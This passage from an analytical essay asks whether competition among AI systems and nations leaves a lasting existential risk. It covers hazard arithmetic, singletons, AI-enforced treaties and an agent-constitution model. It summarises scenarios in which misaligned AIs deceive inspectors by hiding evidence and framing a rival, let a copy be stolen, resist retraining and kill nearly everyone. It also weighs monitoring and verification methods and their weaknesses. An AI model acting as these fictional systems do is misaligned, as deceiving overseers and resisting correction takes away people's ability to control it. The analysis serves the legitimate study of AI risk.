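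Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, so her example is better evidence for the risk of a global catastrophe than of an existential one.

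The main accounts of danger from competition make quite different predictions about how it would unfold.

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A race to build the first powerful AI (Armstrong and colleagues) | One short passage, which ends when somebody wins |
| The same race, repeated with each new generation of AI | A recurring chance of disaster |
| AI that starts to copy itself without human control (Müller and colleagues) | A recurring chance of escape, then a contest with no set end |
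| Selection for selfish AI (Hendrycks) | A steady slide, which may end in a loss of control |
| Christiano's "whimper", Critch's production web, and gradual disempowerment | One slow transition |
| Christiano's "bang" and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | A chance of disaster that rises as dependence or damage builds up |
| Values that evolve towards wanting more descendants (Hanson) | A steady slide for as long as selection continues |

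Only the arguments about repeated races and repeated escapes clearly imply that the danger would return after people had survived it. Gradual disempowerment would instead be one long period of danger. People would have more time to reverse it, but surviving the first fifty years would be little comfort if they had lost half their influence by then.

### How fast the risk would have to fall

If a recurring danger is to end without killing everyone, the hazard has to fall, and it has to fall fast enough. Let h₁ be the hazard in the first century, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving all of them is

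(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

As long as no single hazard is 100%, this product stays above zero only if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states the same condition for a hazard that changes continuously. If X is the hazard added up over all time, the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), which is zero if X is infinite.

A constant hazard always fails this test, however small it is. A hazard that halves every century passes easily, because 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on never exceeds 20%. According to *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), if the hazard falls by the same proportion each period, the whole future is only about as risky as a limited number of periods at the starting level. That number is two if the hazard halves each period, ten if it falls by a tenth, and a hundred if it falls by a hundredth.

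Even if the hazard approaches zero, it may fall too slowly to prevent catastrophe. If it falls as 1/t, from 10% in the first century to 10%/2 in the second, 10%/3 in the third and so on, the total is a tenth of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. That sum grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together come to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, although it may take an extremely long time.

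| Hazard per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 10,000 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| 10%, halving each century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, falling by a tenth each century | 51% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 10%, falling as 1/t | 74% | 59% | 37% | 0% |

After a million years, a hazard that falls as 1/t leaves slightly better odds of survival than one that falls by a tenth each century, even though only the second leaves any chance of surviving forever. For most purposes, the odds over a million years matter more. The table also shows that the starting hazard is a poor guide to long-term survival. A constant hazard of 1% looks much safer for the first few centuries than one that starts at 10% and falls, but it turns out far worse.

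The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, if that risk never changed, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also start from about 0.1% a year today, but in their main simulation the risk later falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for ever.

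In biology, competition can continue for millions of years without making species less likely to go extinct. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) examined how long species of even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and pigs, lasted in the fossil record. Their chance of extinction didn't depend on how long they had already existed. The biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found this pattern in many groups in the 1970s, suggested that each species keeps adapting but so do its rivals, predators and parasites. If the argument for a lasting danger is right, competition involving AI would follow roughly the same pattern. The comparison is limited, though, because people can study their own risk of extinction and make agreements with their rivals, which other animals can't do.

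A long period without disaster may make people think the danger is fading when nothing has changed. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows how this happens when the hazard is constant but nobody knows its size. Suppose people think the hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% per century, so their average estimate is about 5%. If they survive 20 centuries, they should become 89% confident that it is 0.1%, and their average estimate falls to about 1.2%. They are right to worry less, even though the hazard is the same as before. Twenty safe years of AI competition would be much weaker evidence of a low hazard than twenty safe centuries, especially if the technology changed a great deal in that time.

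### One competitor wins

Competition doesn't need a fixed end date to become survivable. Suppose that in each century it has a chance q of ending safely and a chance r of causing a catastrophe, and that both can't happen in the same century. The chance that it ends safely first is

q/(q + r)

If q and r are both 10%, humanity has an even chance. If q is 10% and r is 1%, the chance is about 91%, and if q is 1% and r is 10%, it is about 9%. So humanity has reasonable odds against a hazard that stays constant while competition lasts, provided something is fairly likely to end the competition.

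The competition would end most simply if one competitor defeated the rest. This could be more likely with AI than in earlier competitions, because a developer with the best systems can use them to build the next ones. If its lead grows each time, its rivals may eventually be unable to compete. But rivals can shrink the lead by copying published ideas, hiring the leader's staff or training their systems on its systems' output.

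This ending may not be safe, because the competition affects who wins. If careless developers move faster, the winner will probably be careless. Suppose the chance of an outright win is 10% per century and the chance of some other catastrophe is also 10%, but half of all winners would use their power to deprive everyone else of a future worth having. The chance of a safe ending is then 5% per century and the chance of catastrophe is 15%, so humanity's chance of eventually reaching a safe ending falls from 50% to 25%.

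### Strategies settle down

Competition can also continue after the competitors stop changing. Rivals may reach an equilibrium, like the teams in the race model, and evolving populations often reach a similar state. People might hope that AI competition would become safer once this happened.

A stable population can still be dangerous, however. In the earlier example with 5% correction, the population settles with 45% of agents bending the rules. If each generation of such agents carried a small chance of disaster, that chance would stay the same forever, making long-term survival impossible. The nuclear powers have followed fairly stable strategies of deterrence for decades, yet every year still carries some risk of war.

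An equilibrium is also stable only against the strategies that competitors already have. A new method of deception or a new kind of weapon can upset it at any time. So the danger would end by itself only if competitors reached a safe equilibrium and dangerous innovation stopped.

### Agents fix their values or make deals

Selection takes many generations to change a population, and AI systems may become capable enough to stop the process before it gets far. They might do this through lock-in, where some values or institutions are secure against change for a very long time. They might also make agreements with one another that nobody can break.

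The timing of an agreement matters a great deal. Without correction, the rule-benders in the earlier example grow from 10% of agents to about 22% after ten generations and 93% after fifty. An agreement in the tenth generation would mostly reflect the wishes of agents that follow the rules, but by the fiftieth, most of the agents negotiating would be rule-benders.

Some good traits could survive selection much longer because they use so few resources. An AI system that spent a millionth of its resources on human welfare would grow almost as fast as one that spent nothing. If helping people slowed its growth by one part in a million per generation, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems would take about 690,000 generations to halve. At one generation a day, that would be about 1,900 years. At a thousand generations an hour, the fastest pace Hendrycks mentions, it would be about a month.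 But selection can't work that fast, since a system has to operate for some time before such a small difference in resources affects how many copies it leaves.

In a severe enough conflict, a millionth of an AI system's resources might not be enough to keep people alive. If rival systems used so much energy that they overheated the planet, people would need enormous shelters, and the systems that built them would fall behind.

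Fixing values has limits too. If a thousand AI systems each made their own values permanent, those whose values helped them expand would still outgrow the rest, so selection would continue among the fixed designs. To prevent this, the systems would also have to stop competing, or the good ones would have to be able to copy every useful strategy the others found.

It may also be hard for a system to keep its values while it improves itself. Eubanks argues that self-modification threatens any single intelligent system trying to survive indefinitely. He illustrates the problem with the computer scientist Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. Therefore, no general test can correctly judge the safety of every possible modification. A cautious system could still limit itself to modifications it can check, though this would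 slow it down.

Very capable agents would have a strong reason to avoid wasteful conflict, and it would be surprising if they never found a way to. It is much less clear that they would find it early enough to preserve anything people care about. They could also end the competition by locking in terrible values, which would make the catastrophe permanent.

### Technology matures and people get richer

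Perhaps inventors will eventually run out of dangerous things to invent. If each new technology carries a one-off risk and the number of possible technologies is finite, the total risk from inventing them is also finite. But the technologies would still exist afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology stopped advancing, the hazard would stay at the level it had reached, and a catastrophe would eventually happen. Running out of inventions would therefore end the danger only if the world were extremely safe by then.

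They are more hopeful about growing wealth. In their model, a single planner runs the world, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety. In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard, while halving x reduces it to a quarter. Technology grows by 2% a year.

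At first, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future becomes more valuable, so the planner starts to give some up. The hazard peaks at just under 0.2% a year about 25 years from now, and in the long run it falls by about 0.4% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops.

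The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption. The simulation sets γ at 1.5. If γ is 1, the hazard falls only as 1/t, and if γ is lower, the hazard settles at a constant level. In either case, humanity has no chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think values above 1 fit the economic evidence best.

Competition undermines the assumption of a single planner. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on an earlier version of the model, notes that lower risk is a global public good, meaning that everybody benefits no matter who pays for it. Real spending is therefore likely to be too low. In a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh also expects markets and governments to spend too little on preventing extinction, partly because most of the people who would benefit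 haven't been born.

To estimate this effect with the model, suppose five equal countries each decide how much to give up for safety, counting only the benefit to their own citizens. They then act as the single planner would if the future were worth only a fifth as much. The hazard peaks about 80 years from now instead of 25, at about 0.5% a year, and humanity's chance of surviving for ever drops from 65% to roughly a quarter. The chance stays well above zero because even selfish countries want more safety as they get richer, so the premise that nothing within a competition can end the danger isn't true in general.

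A race for power would be worse. The five countries lose only consumption when they pay for safety, but a company or country in a race may also lose its position. It could get much richer and still feel unable to be cautious, because its rivals would be richer too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines worlds in which nobody uses the extra wealth to reduce the risk. In these worlds, catastrophe is eventually certain whether the hazard keeps rising as the economy grows or rises towards a ceiling.

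Racing can also increase the danger if safety research takes a fixed amount of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which precautions improve at their own pace, however fast dangerous technology develops. Suppose the hazard starts at 10% per century, and after t centuries precautions have divided it by (1 + t)² while dangerous technology has multiplied it by (1 + t)^0.5. Humanity then has an 82% chance of surviving for ever. If a race raises the exponent from 0.5 to 1.5, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 16%, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

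Slower progress isn't always safer. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress leaves people exposed to it, so the safest rate of growth is usually above zero. The aim would be to develop protective technology quickly without speeding up the technology that makes it necessary. Competitors have little reason to favor protective technology unless customers or governments pay for it.

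### Shulman's reasons for expecting safety

In a 2022 comment quoted on the EA Forum, Carl Shulman gave seven reasons for expecting existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching that safe state, and he guesses that the remaining risk would be about one in a million per century. A constant risk of that size would eventually end civilisation, but only after 100 million years on average.

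His reasons depend on competition in different ways:

| Shulman's reason | How competition affects it |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | Very little, though natural disasters are a small part of the risk |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats | Rivals may design threats to get past them |
| Neutral countries can survive a nuclear winter | Very little, unless rivals develop worse weapons |
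| Local production lets damaged economies regrow | Small groups can also produce weapons locally |
| Space settlements survive disasters elsewhere | Hostile rivals may be able to reach the settlements, or grow up in them |
| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI | Aligned systems must stay stronger than the others and remain aligned |
| Technology makes policies stable, for example through AI police that enforce treaties | Rivals must first agree on the treaties |

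We know natural disasters are a small part of the risk because humanity has survived them for so long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is less than 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century. Protection from them would be welcome, but it would hardly affect the danger from competition.

Space settlement and local production rely on having many copies. Eubanks shows how much this can help, using data stored on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in a given year. If the owner starts with one drive, adds another every year and replaces any that fail, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But this works only if the drives fail independently. If anything has even a small constant chance of destroying all of them in the same year, the data will eventually be lost. A hostile AI, unlike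 an asteroid, might be able to attack every settlement at once. Even settlements that survived wouldn't preserve human values if the same competition gradually changed them all.

Only two of the reasons, aligned AI and stable policies, deal with competition directly. In the discussion under *The discount rate is not zero*, another commenter doubted that aligned AI could stop misaligned AI more than 99.9% of the time, and thought the remaining danger might be between 1% and 5% per century. Shulman replied that the solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every person now alive. Once aligned systems had filled it, a newly built misaligned one would have no room to grow explosively, would be hopelessly outnumbered, and would probably be found by AI police.

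This is a good answer to the fear that one rogue system could suddenly take over, but it is less convincing about slow change. A new kind of tree has no room to spread quickly through a mature forest, but a species with a small advantage can still replace the others over many generations. The police might miss a change that was hard to detect or that was also happening to them.

Shulman could reply that AI police would be far better at detection than human developers, and that enormous resources would let them check every new system. That may well be true if aligned systems control almost everything and agree on what to check for. If instead a dozen rival powers each have their own aligned AI, each power's AI police will protect that power from outsiders but may not stop it from threatening the others.

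To prevent war between states, Shulman relies on treaties enforced by jointly built and inspected AI systems. He notes that most states already have a fairly strong monopoly on force within their borders. Until states agreed on these treaties, AI police would only make each state more secure at home, and might even make it more willing to take risks abroad.

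## Ending competition by one authority or a binding agreement

A treaty enforced by AI police might end the rivalry between states, but selection could continue among the AI systems. Selection needs variation, heredity and differences in fitness, so an authority could stop it by removing any one of them. If every AI system had the same values, there would be nothing to select. If each new system took its values from a fixed constitution, it wouldn't inherit the values of whichever earlier system had spread most. Or the authority could let systems differ and pass on their differences, but make sure harmful traits gave them no advantage.

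Suppose one group of AI systems spends part of its income on music and grows by 3% a year, while a second group reinvests everything and grows by 5%. A yearly tax of about 1.9% on the second group's resources would reduce its growth to 3%, so each group's share of all resources would stay constant. But if systems that reinvested everything held 1% of all resources in places where the tax couldn't be collected, they would own as much as everyone else combined after about 240 years. An authority enforcing such a tax therefore has to reach every place where competitors could arise and last as long as they could arise, because the difference in growth returns once the tax ends. It doesn't need to control traits that don't matter, such as which music the systems prefer.

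Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that, under some conditions, only coordinated control of this kind could preserve what people value. He describes two ways digital minds might lose it. In one, minds outsource tasks to standard software modules, and those that outsource more of their thinking do better, until no conscious mind is left. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up art, play and humour. Our ancestors may have kept these activities partly because they showed intelligence or health to possible mates and allies, but a digital mind could prove its abilities with less effort by letting others test it.

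A single country couldn't easily prevent this, because if it subsidised its musicians, it would grow more slowly than countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that the policy has to come from a singleton. His argument assumes that the valued traits are costly and that faster-growing rivals can displace those who keep them. If borders were easy enough to defend, a slow-growing country could keep its musicians without a world authority.

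As Bostrom explains in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton must be secure against threats and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A world democracy or dictatorship could do this, but so could a superintelligent machine. A moral code could also do it, if its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders and enough agents found it worth joining.

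Suppose following the code costs an agent 5% of its income, and the favours it receives would be worth 10% if everyone followed the code. An agent gains by joining only if more than half of all agents already follow it. If followers recognise 60% of impostors, an agent does better by following the code than by pretending to only when more than 83% follow it. If followers recognise fewer than half of impostors, pretending is always better, so even an authority without a government would depend on good detection.

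### One project gains a decisive lead

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a singleton might arise without anyone planning it. The scenario begins with the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The project's board would decide which values to give its AI. If that AI soon led to superintelligence, the project might automate over 99% of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a competing system. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. It depends on how quickly AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much the project needs from outsiders.

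A project this powerful would still need to know that its own AI was aligned, even though it wouldn't need to verify its rivals' promises. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a close rival drops most of its precautions. The winner might therefore have spent very little time checking the AI that would then govern the world.

The prospect of such a victory is also dangerous, because countries outside the project might steal its model, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. Forethought suggests giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. It would be hard to make those assurances credible, since once the project had disarmed everyone else, nobody could punish it for breaking them.

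Forethought would rather have governments run the project than a company, whose chief executive might become a dictator by ignoring the board. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. It doubts that including every country would be safer. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

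Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition of democracies adds far more moral diversity than extending the coalition to everyone. If the coalition represents 100 million people, the first step multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, and the second by only 80. This may be right about diversity, but it gives the billions left out no reason to accept the coalition's rule.

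Competition could continue inside the coalition too. If every citizen had a vote, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. A country that started with 10% of the voters and doubled its population every year would have a majority within four years if the other members didn't grow. Forethought therefore proposes fixing each country's share of the vote, roughly in line with its size. This removes the reward for creating voters, but over time the shares might bear little relation to where people live.

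A small group in charge of the AI would face a more immediate struggle. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superintelligence by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), a committee of 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials controls the leading American AI. Each member can read the others' conversations with it, which makes it harder for any one member to plot against the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues still don't expect the arrangement to last. They think that once the public understood how much power the committee had, its members would have to hand control to democratic institutions or use the AI to end democracy.

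### Rivals build an AI to enforce a treaty

Countries that expected to lose such a race, or feared the damage a war would do, might prefer an agreement. The philosopher William MacAskill outlines one in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Two countries would train all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems. He thinks this should be possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from the numbers that make up its network.

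*AI 2027* describes how such an agreement could fail. In the ending where the race continues, the United States and China build up enormous arsenals, then agree in 2029 to replace their AI systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. The two countries' AIs design it together, and international monitors watch the Americans install it on their chips. Each government can confirm that the other has installed the agreed system, but neither can tell what its goals are. Because both of the AIs that designed it are secretly misaligned, its real goals are a compromise between theirs, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

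In the other ending, the American AI is aligned and the Chinese one isn't. Consensus-1 puts enforcing the treaty ahead of any later orders and any attempt to retrain it. That stops either government from changing the system to cheat the other, but it would also stop both from correcting it if they found they had made a mistake.

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider four ways to check whether a country is secretly developing more powerful AI.

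| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Agents, hackers and satellites look for large training runs | A country may hide a run on a well-guarded server |
| Switching chips off | Inspectors confirm that AI chips aren't running | It is extremely costly, and hidden chips keep working |
| Monitoring chips | Sealed devices report what each chip is doing | Somebody may tamper with the devices |
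| Lie detection | Advanced AI judges whether officials are telling the truth about compliance | Today's detectors work badly, and politicians don't want better ones |

A rule that chips must stay off is the easiest to verify, but it may not be the safest. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a secret data centre with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research about 5% as fast as before. If everyone else stopped completely for 20 years, the cheat would make a year's worth of progress and take the lead. If the others continued under supervision at a tenth of their old speed, they would make two years' worth in the same period and stay ahead. This holds only while computing power limits research, since a cheat with a much better method might need few chips.

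Inspecting an AI's goals could be harder than finding hidden chips. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a fictional 2026 scenario whose writers worked with Kokotajlo's team, the American government has two companies' AIs test each other. One is misaligned, but it has removed the clearest evidence of this from its records and draws attention to everything suspicious about the other. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The government eventually shuts the misaligned AI down, but by then the AI has let Chinese hackers steal a copy. Real inspectors would face the same difficulty if they relied on AI to interpret the evidence and didn't know which AI to trust.

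According to a reader's comment on that scenario, it ends with Consensus-1 limiting one misaligned AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and leaving the rest to people. Fixed shares would remove the reward for growing faster than the other parties, but they wouldn't stop selection inside each share. Companies in the human quarter could still compete, and the ones that cared least about people might take over most of it.

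A treaty between two countries also has to deal with everyone who didn't sign it. This would be easier if the signatories included every country needed to make advanced chips, because they could then refuse to supply outsiders. But outsiders could keep using the chips they already had for years, and they might eventually learn to make their own. The treaty's enforcers would need the power to inspect data centres in countries that had never agreed to inspections.

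In the scenario *AI 2027*, the greatest obstacle to a deal between the United States and China is political. Late in 2027, both countries are already working on technology to verify a deal, but neither wants to look weak or is convinced that the technology would catch the other cheating, so they do nothing. As of early December 2026, no treaty limiting advanced AI seems to bind the two countries. Amodei's proposals that autumn still treated agreement among governments as a goal, and the White House accord is a voluntary arrangement with American companies.

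### Institutions that nobody can change

A world authority would have to last far longer than any government so far. Governments have usually changed because rulers died, their successors wanted something different, or rebels and foreign armies removed them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove many of these causes. An AI could hold a complicated set of values as digital data, which computers can preserve almost perfectly.

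Suppose an authority keeps three copies of every bit in different places, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. Once a year, the authority compares the copies and corrects any that disagrees with the other two. An error survives only if at least two of the three copies flip in the same year, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce the chance further.

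MacAskill explains how this could preserve a whole constitution. The authority would align an AGI with the constitution and give it the power to enforce the rules, including a ban on military AI that didn't obey them. The authority would store copies of the AGI in many places. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.

This last step is less secure than copying data. The original might have to judge successors far more capable than itself, whose reasoning it couldn't follow. Each generation could check the next instead, but then small errors might add up. Even a perfectly preserved text has to apply to cases its writers never imagined. For example, a constitution that protects "persons" might not settle whether a million copies of one digital mind are a million persons.

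Finnveden and colleagues think institutions could easily become very stable, except against worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action. Extra copies protect against accidents, but an intelligent opponent can look for a weakness that all the copies share, and competition produces such opponents. Lock-in can therefore keep an authority in power after it has dealt with its serious rivals, but it is much less help in dealing with them.

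The writer Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes, 2021), he called this a weak point in his case and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) gave a much more detailed argument, though nobody can test a claim about billions of years.

An authority might not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to find ways to stay in power for another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If their chance of losing power were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, they would have about an 81% chance of ruling forever. The arithmetic is the same as for a falling risk to humanity,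 and it applies even if everyone wants the government gone.

### What a single authority could get wrong

Bostrom says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but that under one "all the eggs are in one basket." When a country today adopts a ruinous economic system, some of its people leave, its rivals overtake it, and reformers can point to places that are better run. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere else to go and no better-run country to copy.

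Dictators have also had to rely on people who might turn against them, but a dictator with AI soldiers and officials wouldn't have to. MacAskill adds that people who seized such power would be more likely than most to be cruel or narcissistic, and could avoid ever hearing an argument against their views. A regime that could design new minds could create citizens who approved of it. It might then need no secret police, and its citizens might all seem content to a visitor.

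A well-meaning authority could make permanent mistakes too. If the governments of 1800 had been able to make their laws permanent, many would have kept slavery. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations who start with fewer of the old assumptions, so people who could choose their children's values might prevent that progress without meaning any harm.

Some of the worst dangers of a single authority come from what it would have to do. To protect good values from rivals that wanted only growth, it would have to prevent anyone from creating such rivals, or keep them weak. It might have to restrict reproduction, space settlement, weapons and even research. It would also have to act before a dangerous rival became strong, often before the rival had done anything wrong.

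An authority would have no obvious place to draw the line between ordinary and dangerous ambition. Many people and companies already want money and influence partly for their own sake, and competition could gradually strengthen this tendency. Suppose one new mind in 100,000 is dangerously ambitious, and the authority's test gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If people create a billion minds, the test will flag about 9,900 of the 10,000 dangerous ones and about ten million harmless ones. If the authority restrained every mind flagged, it would restrain roughly a thousand harmless minds for each dangerous one. It could also use the same powers against a movement that would have governed better.

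Bostrom replies to some of these worries by pointing out that a singleton needn't run everything. A superintelligent machine could enforce a few basic conditions, such as a ban on war, and otherwise be almost impossible to notice. It could protect many different societies and let them experiment. This answers the fear of stagnation well, but it doesn't help much if the basic conditions are wrong, since the societies could change everything except the authority above them. Having many societies would also bring back variation, so the authority would have to stop the fastest-growing one from using its success to take control of the rules.

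A lasting danger from competition isn't enough to justify a permanent authority. If competition has a 50% chance of ending safely by itself, an authority with only a 40% chance of being good would make things worse. Waiting may also raise the chance of getting a good authority. Suppose another century of competition carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, but people learn enough in that time to raise that chance from 40% to 60%. The chance of surviving the century and then getting a good authority is 54%, so waiting is better than accepting 40% now. If people learned only enough to raise it to 44%, the combined chance would be 39.6%, and acting now would be slightly better.

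### Whether a temporary ending would be enough

People would probably design a better world government after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. A temporary authority might let them avoid the full risk of competition while they learn. Forethought recommends that an international AGI project start with an arrangement that its members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as governments did with the satellite organisation Intelsat.

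Kokotajlo's team has since published its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the plan, the United States and China make a deal, which each can verify, to ban runaway improvement in AI. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible.

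Even under this plan, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. While the treaty slowed the race to superintelligence, companies could keep replacing workers with AI, and institutions could become less dependent on people. A treaty that prevented a sudden disaster could therefore leave people with less influence by the time it ended.

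A ten-year treaty might give people enough time to learn how to align superintelligence, but any danger that comes from competition itself would return when the treaty ended. Suppose competition then carried a constant 10% risk of human extinction per century. Humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving the next ten centuries, the same as without the treaty. If people had used the treaty period to build institutions that halved the risk in each century after the first, the chance would be about 81%.

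If an agreement had a fixed end date, each country would expect the race to resume and would want to be ready, perhaps by storing chips or training engineers. The reward for cheating early would grow as the date approached. The two laboratories in the earlier example followed a similar pattern, taking care in the first eight of their ten races and rushing the last two.

Countries could avoid a countdown to the treaty's expiry by ending it only when certain conditions were met. For example, a statement signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. But somebody would have to decide when the conditions had been met, and the people running the treaty might prefer to stay in charge. To limit this risk, members could require a vote every few years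 to renew the treaty, and could train the enforcing AI to stop if the vote failed. They would have to verify that part of its training as carefully as the rest, because an AI strong enough to keep everyone else from competing could also stop members from ending its authority.

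## Keeping competition within safe limits

People may not have to end competition if they can change which behaviour it rewards. Football clubs compete fiercely, but mostly by training harder and buying better players, because the league would expel a club that bribed referees. However, following such a rule usually means giving up some advantage, and enforcing it usually takes resources, so competition may favour whoever quietly drops the rule.

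In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could enforce such a rule on one another after people lost control of them. Each agent has a constitution, a short list of written principles that it consults before every decision. People write the first constitutions, which then change and compete.

### Rules that agents enforce on one another

In the model economy, AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops. In each round, every barley farm meets a random hops farm, and each reads the other's constitution. If both agree to trade, they brew beer. Each farm gives a share s of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms then close, and the more a farm has invested, the more likely a copy of its constitution is to fill a vacant place. Giving beer to people slows a farm's growth and brings it nothing in return.

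Suppose 90 of 100 farms give away half their beer and the other ten give nothing. If all the farms trade with each other, each generous farm invests half a unit and each selfish farm invests a full unit. The selfish farms make up 10% of the farms but win 18% of the vacant places, so they spread. But if generous farms refuse to trade with selfish ones, a generous farm finds a willing partner 90% of the time and a selfish farm only 10% of the time. The selfish farms then win 2.4% of the vacant places and die out.

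Farms can also stop refusing to trade with selfish farms. A farm that gave away half its beer but traded with anybody would lose nothing, because no other farm would punish it. Once such lax farms were common, selfish farms would find partners again. The strict farms could refuse to trade with lax ones too, but then nobody would punish a farm that skipped this extra check. Chassang proves that any finite series of such rules can fail this way, starting with the last rule. A rule that includes itself avoids this problem. Farms that follow it trade only with farms at least as strict as themselves, and being as strict includes having this same rule. Chassang calls these farms norm enforcers.

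A population is deterministically stable if it returns to its original state after a small enough invasion by any one new type. This definition assumes a population so large that the effects of chance average out, in which types that invest more than average grow and the rest shrink. A population of norm enforcers is stable in this sense and can drive out invaders that make up less than (1 − s)/(2 − s) of the population, which is a third if s is one half. An entirely selfish population is also deterministically stable.

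In a real population, new types keep appearing, and luck matters. The test for stochastic stability uses a fixed number of farms, N, each of which changes type with a small probability ε per round. A state is stochastically stable if the fraction of time the population spends in it over the very long run does not approach zero as ε does.

Norm enforcers do badly here. With ten farms and half the beer going to people, a single selfish newcomer has about a 1 in 38 chance of taking over from enforcers, while a single enforcer has a 1 in 19,683 chance of taking over from selfish farms. If individual farms are equally likely to switch in either direction, the population is selfish 99.8% of the time. With N farms and a share s of the beer going to people, the ratio of time spent as enforcers to time spent selfish is (1 − s)^(N−1), which falls quickly as N grows.

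The enforcers could still last for a very long time if newcomers were rare. With 100 farms, Chassang's formula gives a lone selfish newcomer about one chance in 270 quadrillion of taking over. The enforcers do badly in the long run because recovering from a collapse would be even less likely than the collapse.

Chassang's solution is a pragmatic enforcer, which is strict only when enough others follow the same rule. In one version, pragmatic farms trade with anybody and give people nothing while they are a minority. Once they make up half the population, they trade only with one another. They start giving beer to people when they exceed 85% of the population, and give the full half from 95%. The table shows the share of vacant places that selfish farms win against each rule. Selfish farms spread when this figure is higher than their share of the population.

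| Rule the other farms follow | 10% selfish | 30% selfish | 40% selfish | 60% selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give half, trade with anybody | 18% | 46% | 57% | 75% |
| Norm enforcement | 2.4% | 27% | 47% | 82% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 1.6% | 16% | 31% | 60% |

The share of pragmatic farms never falls on average, and in a population of ten farms, all ten would be pragmatic about 99% of the time. This assumes that farms gain and lose the rule equally often. If they were 100 times as likely to lose it as to gain it, all ten would be pragmatic just under half the time.

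Pragmatic farms also give people nothing whenever the farms are losing. People who needed the beer to live couldn't wait for the majority to recover, so spending even 1% of the time in the wrong state could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

### The farming game with language models

Chassang also had OpenAI's gpt-6-luna run 100 farms for 100 rounds, ten times for each starting constitution. Forty farms changed hands each round. The model revised every constitution to record useful facts, such as which seeds grew best. The pragmatic farms were milder than in the theory. They gave 30% of their beer even after trading with a farm that had no commitment to sharing, and they relaxed their trading rules when people's share of all beer fell below 40%.

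| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Units given to people | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give half, trade with anybody | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
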